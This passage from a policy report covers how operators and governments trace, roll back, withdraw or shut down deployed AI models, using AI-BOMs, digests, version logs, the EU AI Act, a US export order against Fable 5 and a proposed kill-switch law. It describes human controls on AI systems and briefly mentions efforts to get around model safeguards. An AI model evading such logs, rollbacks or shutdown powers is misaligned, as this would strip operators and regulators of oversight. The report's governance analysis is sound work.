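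Google said it wanted to stop people who weren't developers from using Gemma as a source of facts, and removing it from one website was a sensible way to do that. If the weights had been dangerous, Google could have deleted its downloads too. That would have prevented some new copies, but existing copies would have kept working, and their owners could have uploaded them elsewhere under other names.

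A developer can still reduce the harm from a faulty open-weight model by publishing a warning with the digests of the bad files, asking model hubs and hosting companies to stop offering them, and releasing a corrected version. But it cannot force anyone to stop using the bad files. Someone who wants the dangerous version has no reason to stop, and even careful operators may never see the warning.

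The same lack of control protects customers. If the pharmacy's base model had been a hosted one like Fable 5, the pharmacy could have lost its assistant on a Friday evening because of a dispute it had no part in. With its own copy of the weights, it can keep running the assistant as long as it likes. A developer therefore can't offer customers complete protection from sudden withdrawal and also keep the power to recall a dangerous model. It has to choose before release, because publishing the weights can't be reversed.

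### What a withdrawal leaves behind

Even a hosted model's past answers remain after the operator switches it off. xAI was still working to remove Grok's offensive posts from X about three hours after disabling the chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). People may still remember a deleted post or have a screenshot of it. Programmers who used Fable 5 to write software before 12 June still had that software afterwards, including any mistakes in it.

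Decisions people make on an assistant's advice are harder to reverse than posts. A pharmacy customer may already have taken the two medicines, or told a relative that they were safe together. Another may have cancelled a doctor's appointment because the assistant's answer reassured her. The January assistant can't correct any of this, because it has no record of what the February one told them.

The operator has to find these people, and how much work that takes depends on its records. Suppose the February assistant gave 10,000 answers a day for 37 days, or 370,000 in all. Suppose also that one question in 1,000 was about this pair of medicines, and that 4% of the answers to those questions were wrong. If the pharmacy had saved the conversations, staff could search them, read the 370 relevant answers, find the 15 or so that were wrong and telephone those customers the same day. If it had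 kept only the times and version numbers, it would know that the February assistant had written all 370,000 answers but not which ones were dangerous, so it would have to warn everyone who had used it.

Anthropic kept Fable 5's prompts and answers for up to 30 days for a related reason. It wanted to be able to study attempts to get around the safeguards after they had happened, though it acknowledged that the policy hurt it with customers. Keeping records for 30 days would have been a week too short for the pharmacy, which could not have told which of the February assistant's earliest customers it needed to call.

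## What keeps organisations from adopting these controls

Companies adopt a control more readily when they benefit from it themselves. A pharmacy that logs which model version wrote each answer pays for the log, but it is also the first to need it when a customer complains. When the developer of the pharmacy's base model signs the files and lists the training data, most of the benefit goes to the pharmacy, even though the developer does the work.

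| Control | Who does the work | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a published model | Its developer | Everyone who downloads it |
| Inventory of a product sold to others | The supplier | Buyers and investigators |
| Attested training record | The developer or the training platform | Buyers, courts and regulators |
| Checking digests and signatures | Whoever loads the model | The same company and its customers |
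| Log of versions and settings | The operator | The operator, its customers and investigators |
| Stored earlier versions | The operator | The operator and its customers |

Developers and suppliers therefore have little reason to sign, list or attest anything unless buyers or the law require it. Operators can start keeping logs and storing versions without waiting for anyone else.

### Why suppliers and buyers wait for each other

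Friedman and Leiserson (2026) explain how this works for AI-BOMs in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US security policy non-profit. Friedman led efforts to promote SBOMs inside the US government, so he is both an expert on inventories and an advocate for them.

Friedman and Leiserson say buyers struggle to ask for useful information because nobody has agreed on what an AI-BOM must contain. Toolmakers then don't know what to build, and suppliers may do nothing or spend money collecting data that does little to reduce risk. CycloneDX and SPDX define how to write information down, but not which information every supplier should provide. The G7 agencies call their list of elements "not mandatory", and Friedman and Leiserson think some of the elements, such as security controls, are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently.

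They propose working on supply and demand together. On the supply side, a neutral non-profit would bring developers, cloud companies, security specialists, governments and users together to agree on a short list of fields. The memo suggests a starting point:

| | Realistic to ask for now | Needs more work first |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Name, version or date, location, digest or similar check, sensitivity, licence, supplier, creator, links to documentation | Original sources, parent datasets, country of origin, processing history |
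| Models | Name, version, identifiers, digest or similar check, licence, supplier, original developer, parent models, links to documentation | Role in the system, intended uses, safeguards |

An ordinary SBOM would cover the software around the model. Unlike the G7 list, this one has a separate field for parent models.

Buyers would begin with a looser requirement that they could write into contracts today. A supplier would have to keep an inventory of the models, datasets, software and services in its product, and use it to work out quickly whether a newly discovered problem affects that product. The supplier could choose the format and keep the inventory private. The payment card industry already has a similar rule for custom software. Under such a contract, the pharmacy could ask whether a supplier's model was trained on a particular tainted dataset and get an answer without seeing the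 full inventory.

The buyer would have to trust the supplier's answer. Friedman and Leiserson expect contract law, penalties for false claims and outside certifiers to reduce this risk, and they want the arrangement to lead eventually to a requirement to share AI-BOMs. Their draft legal text allows 540 days to agree on the list and another 180 to write it into purchasing rules. A process that began in January 2027 would reach new contracts around the end of 2028.

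This plan needs a buyer large enough to insist that suppliers answer. A government can refuse to buy from a supplier that won't, but the pharmacy usually lacks that influence. The memo also doesn't estimate what an AI-BOM costs to produce, which a reluctant supplier would want to know first.

### Trade secrets and hosted models

Many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and their models' lineage as trade secrets, so this information is often missing for the most widely used models, as Friedman and Leiserson point out. A list of datasets could help a competitor build a similar model, or help a copyright owner decide whom to sue. Even on Hugging Face, where developers publish their weights, Erfan and colleagues found a named dataset for only 39% of the models they checked.

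A supplier can protect its secrets and still give buyers useful information by marking an entry as withheld instead of leaving it out. CISA says the supplier should then give customers a way to ask about withheld security information, and that customers may consider the inventory incomplete if essential details are missing. A supplier can also answer narrow questions about what it withholds. For example, a European company might want to avoid models trained on data collected outside any privacy law. The supplier or an outside assessor could certify that a model used no such data, without naming the sources.

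Buyers of hosted models receive no files, so they have nothing to verify. An inventory of a hosted service also goes out of date quickly. CISA warns that sending a new one after every change could overwhelm both the provider and the customer, and suggests that customers could fetch snapshots automatically instead. Even a current inventory lists only a system's components and doesn't record how the system behaved at a particular moment.

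A company that rents its model from a provider can still keep its own record of the snapshot it requested, the prompt it sent and the time of each answer. The record won't show changes inside the provider's serving stack, but it will rule out many mistakes on the company's side.

### Tools, keys and upkeep

A company that decides to write inventories has to choose among overlapping formats and tools. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveyed organisations about ordinary SBOMs in late 2025. Its *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026) reports that 44% used CycloneDX, 29% SPDX, 17% a proprietary format and 11% no standard format. Government specialists at a meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) complained that two tools can produce different inventories for the same program. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) also lists poor coordination between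 business units among the barriers.

To keep the work manageable, the SPDX group chose 36 of the 103 fields it considered for AI systems and made only five compulsory for a model and six for a dataset, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*. It postponed fields for configuration and deployment because these were hard to capture. The resulting format was easier to adopt, but it lacked the information that would have helped most with Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026.

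Signing requires managing keys, which is hard for a small team, although Sigstore removes much of the work. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) describes interviews with 17 experienced security practitioners, who found Sigstore easier than managing keys but had trouble fitting it into their existing systems. They also had privacy concerns and met obstacles within their organisations. A pharmacy with no security specialists would probably find Sigstore harder to adopt.

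Inventories also need upkeep, because every fine-tune produces a new model. A machine learning engineer at a start-up told the SPDX researchers that the company usually put off documentation and then spent a lot of time explaining undocumented work. In ENISA's survey, 74% of respondents had at least partly automated SBOM creation for each release, but only 52% had done so for later updates.

AI systems make this harder by adding tools and agents around the model. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) reports that Snyk, a company that sells security tools, examined AI-BOM scans from 3,044 customer accounts, covering about 1.39 million code repositories. It found signs of agent software in 1,004 of the accounts. An inventory that listed only models would miss that software. The figures come from a vendor and cover only customers with a successful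 scan, so they don't show how many companies keep AI-BOMs.

### Few buyers ask, and few people read the answers

Nobody seems to have published a representative survey of AI-BOM adoption. The nearest substitutes are surveys of ordinary SBOMs, but AI-BOM adoption is probably lower because SBOMs are older and have better tools.

ENISA received 334 responses but published no response rate. About 65% came from organisations with more than 250 employees, and over 80% from companies directly affected by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which will require SBOMs. The respondents were therefore more likely than most companies to have started adopting SBOMs. Overall, 78% had started, but 44% were still at the pilot or limited stage and only 9% had a mature, fully automated process.

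Around a quarter of companies with fewer than 50 employees reported a mature process, compared with 6% of large ones. But this group made up only about 16% of the sample, so the figure represents roughly 13 companies. Some of them may sell SBOM tools, the second most common way the very smallest companies were involved with SBOMs.

Respondents had made much more progress in producing SBOMs than in getting or using them:

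| ENISA's question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How often do you receive an SBOM with software you buy? | Never 39%, rarely 39%, always 2% |
| Do your contracts with suppliers require one? | Always 10%, case by case 37%, planned 27% |
| How many of your suppliers provide adequate ones? | At most a quarter of them, 45%; at least three-quarters, 2% |
| Who mainly uses SBOMs? | Security teams 34%, developers 34%, legal teams 15%, purchasing teams 5% |
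| How large is the gap between producing and using them? | Significant 23%, moderate 44%, none 7% |

The low figure for purchasing teams matters because these teams write the contracts. They might use SBOMs to compare suppliers before they buy, but *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of earlier research, cites interviewees who thought this impractical because the product often isn't final when the buyer has to choose.

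*Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (Williams and Migues, 2025) found even less use of SBOMs. Williams interviewed 61 people at nine companies in 2022 and 2023, and each company received a score from 0 to 1 for each of 73 security tasks. A score of 0.25 could mean, for example, that one team was trying the task out, and 1 meant that every team did it. The nine companies averaged 0.19 for delivering SBOMs, 0.08 for delivering provenance records and 0.03 for using SBOMs from others. An average of 0.03 means that only one of the nine companies had started on the task.

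The nine companies had mature security teams and had asked for an assessment, so typical companies were probably doing less. However, the interviews are at least three years old, and ENISA's results suggest that SBOMs have become more common since then.

Some buyers wouldn't know how to use an inventory. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) describes a "utilisation problem" in which software developers send SBOMs to organisations such as hospitals or shops, whose staff have no process for using them. The problem isn't new, as *SBOM Challenges for Developers* (2025) cites a 2022 Linux Foundation survey of 412 organisations in which 76% were working on SBOMs but respondents were unsure what customers gained from them.

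### What is cheap and what is expensive

Keeping old models ready for a rollback can cost very little if they are only stored, or a great deal if they are kept running. Prices vary between providers, so the figures used here are round assumptions: $25 a month to store a terabyte and $3 an hour to rent an accelerator, the kind of processor that runs large models. A model with 1 TB of weights needs about sixteen accelerators with 80 GB of memory each. The pharmacy's model runs on one accelerator and takes up about 24 GB, counting both the full-size and compressed versions.

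| What the company keeps | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty stored versions of a 1 TB model | 20 TB × $25 × 12 months | $6,000 |
| One spare copy of that model, loaded and ready | 16 accelerators × $3 × 8,760 hours | About $420,000 |
| A spare fleet of ten such copies | Ten times as much | About $4.2 million |
| Twenty stored versions of the pharmacy's model | 0.48 TB × $25 × 12 months | $144 |
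| One spare accelerator for the pharmacy | $3 × 8,760 hours | About $26,000 |

On these assumptions, keeping one spare copy of the large model loaded costs 70 times as much as storing all twenty versions. Even if storage cost five times as much and accelerators a fifth as much, the spare would still cost nearly three times as much as the storage.

The pharmacy could save money by renting a spare accelerator only for the first 40 days after each release. This would cost $2,880 per release and would have covered the 37 days before it discovered the February fault. But if it released a new version every six weeks, it would be renting the spare almost all year. A cheaper option is to keep the previous version in the server's ordinary memory, as vLLM allows, and accept a short delay when switching back to it.

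Storage prices don't include the staff time needed to test an old model. Testing the January assistant with today's filters would probably cost the pharmacy more than storing it for a decade. A company can limit that work by testing only the one or two versions it might realistically return to and storing the rest as evidence.

Checking digests during downloads and logging versions add very little cost, while attested training needs special hardware or an outside platform, and someone who understands the results.

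### Is the paperwork worth it?

Sceptics argue that companies spend more effort on these records than the added security justifies. The US Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, adopted this view in January 2026. Its *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) cancelled a policy that required suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices. It called the policy's processes "unproven and burdensome" and said they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still choose to ask for software bills of materials (SBOMs) in their contracts.

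The surveys partly support the sceptics. The nine companies that Williams and Migues studied averaged 0.97 for automated security scanning and 0.03 for using SBOMs, so even teams that took supply chain security seriously had put their effort into other measures. None of the surveys measured whether companies with inventories suffered less harm.

Some in the industry did not find the attestations a burden. Lipner, who directs the industry body SAFECode, writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that SAFECode was more concerned that the rules covered only some of the recommended practices. He thinks any company with a mature security programme would produce most of the evidence anyway. That may be true of large software companies, but it does little to reduce the burden on a small supplier without such a programme.

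Supporters of the controls also reply that software can automate most of the work. Radanliev and colleagues built a system that creates AI-BOMs automatically and compares them with lists of known vulnerabilities. It cut analysts' time per check from 110 minutes to 41, which would save a company about 14 hours a year if it released a new version every month, or about 420 if it released daily. The tests were controlled replays of data analysis jobs, so savings in ordinary use may be smaller. The system also missed about one in twelve vulnerabilities.

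Automation can't supply information that developers never published. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* reports that a large software company could complete only 40% of the fields when it tried to automatically fill in AI-BOMs for other developers' models. AI-BOMs produced this way may also go unused. Automating their production is more useful if another program reads each one and alerts staff only when a component needs attention.

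Staff don't have to remember to check a model if the software that loads it checks its digests by default and won't start when they don't match. Developers of the main libraries would have to build this in only once, and millions of users would benefit. Digests are a more practical place to start than signatures because so few developers currently sign their models.

The sceptics are persuasive about unread inventories that suppliers write to satisfy a contract, but less so about records that a company keeps for its own use. OMB itself still requires every agency to maintain a complete inventory of its software and hardware.

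### What the pharmacy could adopt first

The pharmacy can't make its suppliers disclose more, but it can control its own releases. The smallest set of controls that would have helped in March and April has five parts:

1. Save every release under its own version name, in storage that staff can add to but not overwrite. Include the full-size and compressed weights, tokenizer, chat template, prompt, filters, settings and engine version.
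2. Download the base model by its exact commit, save a manifest of digests with each release, and have the servers check the digests whenever they download the files.
3. Log the version and configuration number beside each answer, and keep these entries for years. For privacy, delete the conversations themselves after a few months.
4. Have the training script write down the base model's commit, the dataset's digest and the finished model's digest.
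5. Let the person on duty roll back without asking a manager, and practise doing so after each release.

The pharmacy would pay for all of this and get most of the benefit. Staff could have used the log to identify the version that answered on 14 March, and the training script's notes to find the other affected models. With a saved January release and some practice, they could have replaced the February assistant within hours of learning about the fault.

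Storing twenty releases would cost about $12 a month at the assumed price. Setup might take one engineer a week or two, but that is a guess, since nobody seems to have published timings for a company this size.

If the pharmacy has time for only two of these controls, it should save its releases and keep the log. Staff can compute digests later from saved files, but they can't recreate a model they have overwritten or, without a log, find out which version produced a given answer to a customer.

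Other controls can wait until the pharmacy has a particular reason to add them. It should sign its models if it gives them to other companies, which would need to know who made them. If a customer asks for an AI-BOM, the training script's notes already contain the entries that are hardest to reconstruct. Attested training would be worth paying for if a court or regulator might not accept the pharmacy's own records. The pharmacy can probably do without a second accelerator, because customers could phone a pharmacist if the assistant were unavailable for an hour.

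## Should the law require these controls?

The pharmacy can save its own releases and keep its own log, but it can't make the developer of its base model list the training data or make another company stop serving a dangerous model. A government could require both. The EU has passed laws that require some of this, but it has postponed many of the most relevant duties. The United States relies mostly on voluntary guidance and state laws. When the federal government wanted two models withdrawn in June 2026, it used export controls.

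### What EU law requires

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI in products that need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

Companies don't have to meet these duties yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers explain in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that compliance was harder than expected because technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up supervision.

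Duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, already apply. According to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the amendment doesn't suspend them. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can meet these duties.

The table gives the time limits in the original versions of the two laws and the code. Steptoe says the AI Act's core requirements are unchanged, though later amendments may have altered details.

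| Source of the duty | Who has to comply | What it demands | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, automatic logs | Companies with high-risk systems | A log | Keep for at least 6 months |
| AI Act, technical documentation | Providers of high-risk systems | An identifier for the version and part of an inventory | Keep for 10 years |
| AI Act, corrective action | Providers of high-risk systems | A correction, withdrawal, shutdown or recall | Immediately, once the provider has reason to think the system breaks the rules |
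| AI Act, serious incidents | Providers of high-risk systems | A report to the authorities | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for the most widespread or disruptive cases |
| Code of practice, documentation | Developers of general-purpose models that sign it | An identifier and part of an inventory | Keep for 10 years |
| Code of practice, serious incidents | Signatories with the most capable models | A report to the authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
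| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | A machine-readable inventory of at least the main components | From 11 December 2027 |

The AI Act uses "withdrawal" more narrowly than engineers do, to mean ending the supply of a system to new users. A "recall" includes disabling copies already in use, so an authority that wanted to protect the pharmacy's customers would need to order a recall.

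The Act requires logs that help people trace risks and monitor the system, but for most systems it doesn't list what each entry must contain. So a company could keep logs for six months without recording which weights, prompt and filters produced each answer. Its documentation would identify the version it released, but wouldn't show which version answered a particular customer during a canary release.

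The incident rules do more to protect evidence. A provider must investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The pharmacy could still roll back under this rule, as long as it kept the February files.

The code's documentation form for general-purpose models has fields for the model's name, any models it derives from and evidence of authenticity, such as a digest if the developer distributes the files. But the AI Act exempts most freely licensed open-weight models from the documentation duty. The developer of the pharmacy's base model would have to publish a summary of the training data, though it might not have to produce the other documentation.

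The pharmacy might avoid most of these rules. A general customer assistant isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The assistant might count as a medical device if the pharmacy offered it as a tool for checking treatments. Even then, the high-risk duties would start in August 2028, more than two years after the customer went to hospital. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products that companies supply to others, so it is more likely to affect the pharmacy's software suppliers than an assistant on its own website.

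Authorities can also order a withdrawal or recall. The amendment gives a larger role to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, which supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group made both. When a national authority asks it to act on one of these systems, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. That would be far too long if a chatbot were giving dangerous advice, so in practice much depends on the provider's duty to act immediately.

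### Guidance and state laws in the United States

The G7 guidance on AI-BOMs is voluntary. Morgan Lewis expects it to matter anyway, because buyers and insurers may copy it into contracts and questionnaires, and it could influence what counts as reasonable care.

Some US industries already have binding rules about inventories of ordinary software. Since March 2023, companies seeking approval for certain connected medical devices have had to provide a software bill of materials (SBOM), and the Food and Drug Administration may refuse to accept an application if the SBOM is inadequate. The Commerce Department chose a lighter rule for internet-connected cars. It planned to make companies file an inventory every year but dropped the idea after they objected that the information was sensitive. Companies must instead certify that they have checked their supply chains and keep supporting documents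 that the department can ask to see.

States have gone further on incidents at frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models. California's law, as signed in 2025, requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's, signed later that year, allows 72 hours. Both laws are about catastrophic risks, so neither would require the pharmacy to report its wrong advice.

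### The export order against Anthropic

Congress hasn't passed a safety law for frontier models, so the government needed another legal basis for its order of 12 June 2026. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department regularly sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

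The letter gave two grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

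The main dispute is over whether using a model remotely counts as an export. A foreign customer who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the weights. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet isn't an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress is also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department doesn't already have that power.

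The firm raises other problems. The department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, although an earlier rule covered models' weights. The order also applied to foreigners from every country, while the military intelligence regulation names particular countries.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported ability to find and exploit software flaws gives the Commerce Department a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. But one of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. The department ended the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*), so a court may never decide whether the government had that authority.

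Even if the order was lawful, export controls are a poor substitute for a recall power, because they restrict who may use a model without requiring anyone to make it safer. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, it could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans without fixing the weakness in its safeguards. Just Security also criticises private, one-off orders for leaving companies and the public unsure what the danger is. It adds that the department may have no other option unless the government accepts broader safety rules.

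### What the bills in Congress would allow

Several bills would give regulators clearer powers, but none is law. Any that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

| Bill | What the government could do | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Block dangerous models, though without binding federal safety standards | Introduced in July, since revised |
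| MONITOR Act | Refuse the approval that an advanced model would need before release | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Block dangerous models, and stop one in an emergency | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a company to shut down or limit a model in an emergency | Introduced in July |

The first three proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Jacobs describes the Act's emergency power as limited to "serious and immediate danger" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

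The AI Kill Switch Act deals most directly with withdrawal. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Companies could face fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking that ability and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). CISA would decide which companies, models and emergencies the law covered.

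An order to limit a model may be harder to follow than an order to shut it down. In June, Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for all users, but it could not switch it off only for foreigners. Regulators would therefore need to know in advance which partial restrictions a company can apply.

Lawmakers also disagree about whether federal law should override state AI laws. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June, would have overridden state rules on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. By December, none of the three bills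 that Hashim and colleagues compared would override stronger state laws, so a company might have to meet different reporting deadlines.

### The case for legal duties

Supporters of legal duties argue that buyers can't demand these controls because they can't see which developers have them. The pharmacy can compare two models' prices and test scores, but it can't tell which developer keeps old versions or knows exactly what its model learned from. A careful developer pays for this work and has trouble proving that it makes a difference, so it may lose customers to a cheaper competitor. A legal duty would apply to both developers, and the pharmacy would benefit without having to negotiate.

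People who prefer voluntary standards reply that large buyers can negotiate for everyone. Once a supplier has written an inventory for a government or a bank, it can give the pharmacy a copy at almost no cost. This could work, but progress has been slow, and few of the organisations in ENISA's survey always required an SBOM in their contracts.

A recall also needs a law that defines when a model is too dangerous to stay in use. In June the White House reportedly asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and Anthropic declined. With no such law, the government turned to export controls. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that no law guarantees that developers of the most powerful models can shut them down when something goes wrong.

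Opponents of a recall power can cite the same events. The government's order cut off hospitals and companies in Britain over a weakness that Anthropic considered minor, and a permanent power could lead to more orders like it. But the government was able to issue the June order without such a law, and there was no agreed threshold, public explanation or procedure designed for appeals about AI safety. A law could require all three, so June's events support a narrow recall power more than they support having none.

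### The case for voluntary standards

The case against mandates is strongest where the law would depend on methods that don't exist yet. The EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because the technical standards were late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, arguing that the proposal's risk evaluations, audits and purchasing rules all rely on methods that nobody has developed. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI policy organisation, warns in a statement published by Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." He still supports the FRONTIER Act because he thinks independent verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can.

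Supporters of mandates reply that this objection applies mostly to safety tests, because it is still hard to judge whether a model is dangerous. Recording which model answered a question is ordinary engineering. AI-BOM formats are less settled, so a law could leave the format open and require a result, such as a supplier telling a customer within five days whether a product contains a particular model or dataset.

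Forced disclosure can also do harm. Inventories may reveal trade secrets, and a public collection of them would help attackers find every system that uses a vulnerable component. The rule for connected cars suggests a compromise in which companies keep the records and hand them over when a regulator asks. This would give an investigator most of what a public inventory offers, but it wouldn't help the pharmacy choose between suppliers.

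The objection to fixed deadlines is more specific to AI models. Suppose a law gave operators one hour to return to an earlier version after a report of serious harm. If the earlier version had a dangerous flaw that the newer one fixed, the pharmacy would have to break the law or expose its customers to that flaw again.

A law can avoid this by setting a deadline for stopping the harm and letting the operator choose the method. The pharmacy could then block questions about combining medicines, roll back, or switch off the assistant. The AI Act already takes roughly this approach by letting a provider correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system. Some risk would remain for services that people can't easily do without, such as a model a hospital uses to plan treatment. For those, an authority should be able to extend the deadline while the operator moves users to something else.

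### Which duties are feasible now

A legal deadline should allow more time than an operator's own target, because companies that miss a legal deadline face penalties and because the public evidence comes from a few cases. The assessments below are inferences from those cases and the costs described earlier.

| Possible duty | Feasible now? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every released version, with digests | Yes | Storing twenty versions of a 1 TB model costs about $6,000 a year at the assumed price |
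| Log the version and configuration for each answer, and keep the log for six months | Yes | At 10,000 answers a day, the log takes up less than 400 MB |
| Keep an inventory of direct components and produce it on request | Yes, for a company's own products | Training software can write most of it automatically |
| Stop serving a hosted model within 24 hours of an order | Yes, on the company's own service | One customer lost Fable 5 after 4 hours 38 minutes |
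| Return all users to an earlier version within 24 hours | Not for every company | OpenAI took about 24 hours, but Microsoft expected to need weeks |
| List all the training data behind a base model | Only for its developer | Only 39% of the popular Hugging Face models studied had a named dataset |
| Prove how a frontier model was trained | No | Published tests have used far smaller training runs |
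| Recall downloaded weights | No | The developer doesn't control the copies |

The first two duties would have helped the pharmacy's investigator most, and even small companies could afford them. The logging duty has to specify what each entry must contain, or it could leave the same gap as the AI Act. It should also cover the serving stack, since none of the six faults Anthropic described in 2025 and 2026 involved a reported change to a model's weights.

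Companies can report incidents within days if the first report can be incomplete. Hugging Face announced its July intrusion three days after the last recorded action and published a fuller timeline 11 days later. But Anthropic needed weeks to trace some of its faults, so a deadline for explaining the cause would often lead companies to guess. The reporting period should start when the company learns of the harm. This gives companies an incentive not to look for harm, which is another reason to require logs that a regulator can inspect.

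Regulators could ask a company to rehearse a shutdown on a small part of its service and record how long it took. The rehearsal should include cloud companies that run the model on their own machines, because nobody has published how long AWS took to finish removing Fable 5.

A law could require developers to publish the digests of faulty files and require model hubs to stop offering those files within a day or two, but nobody could comply with a requirement to recall open weights.
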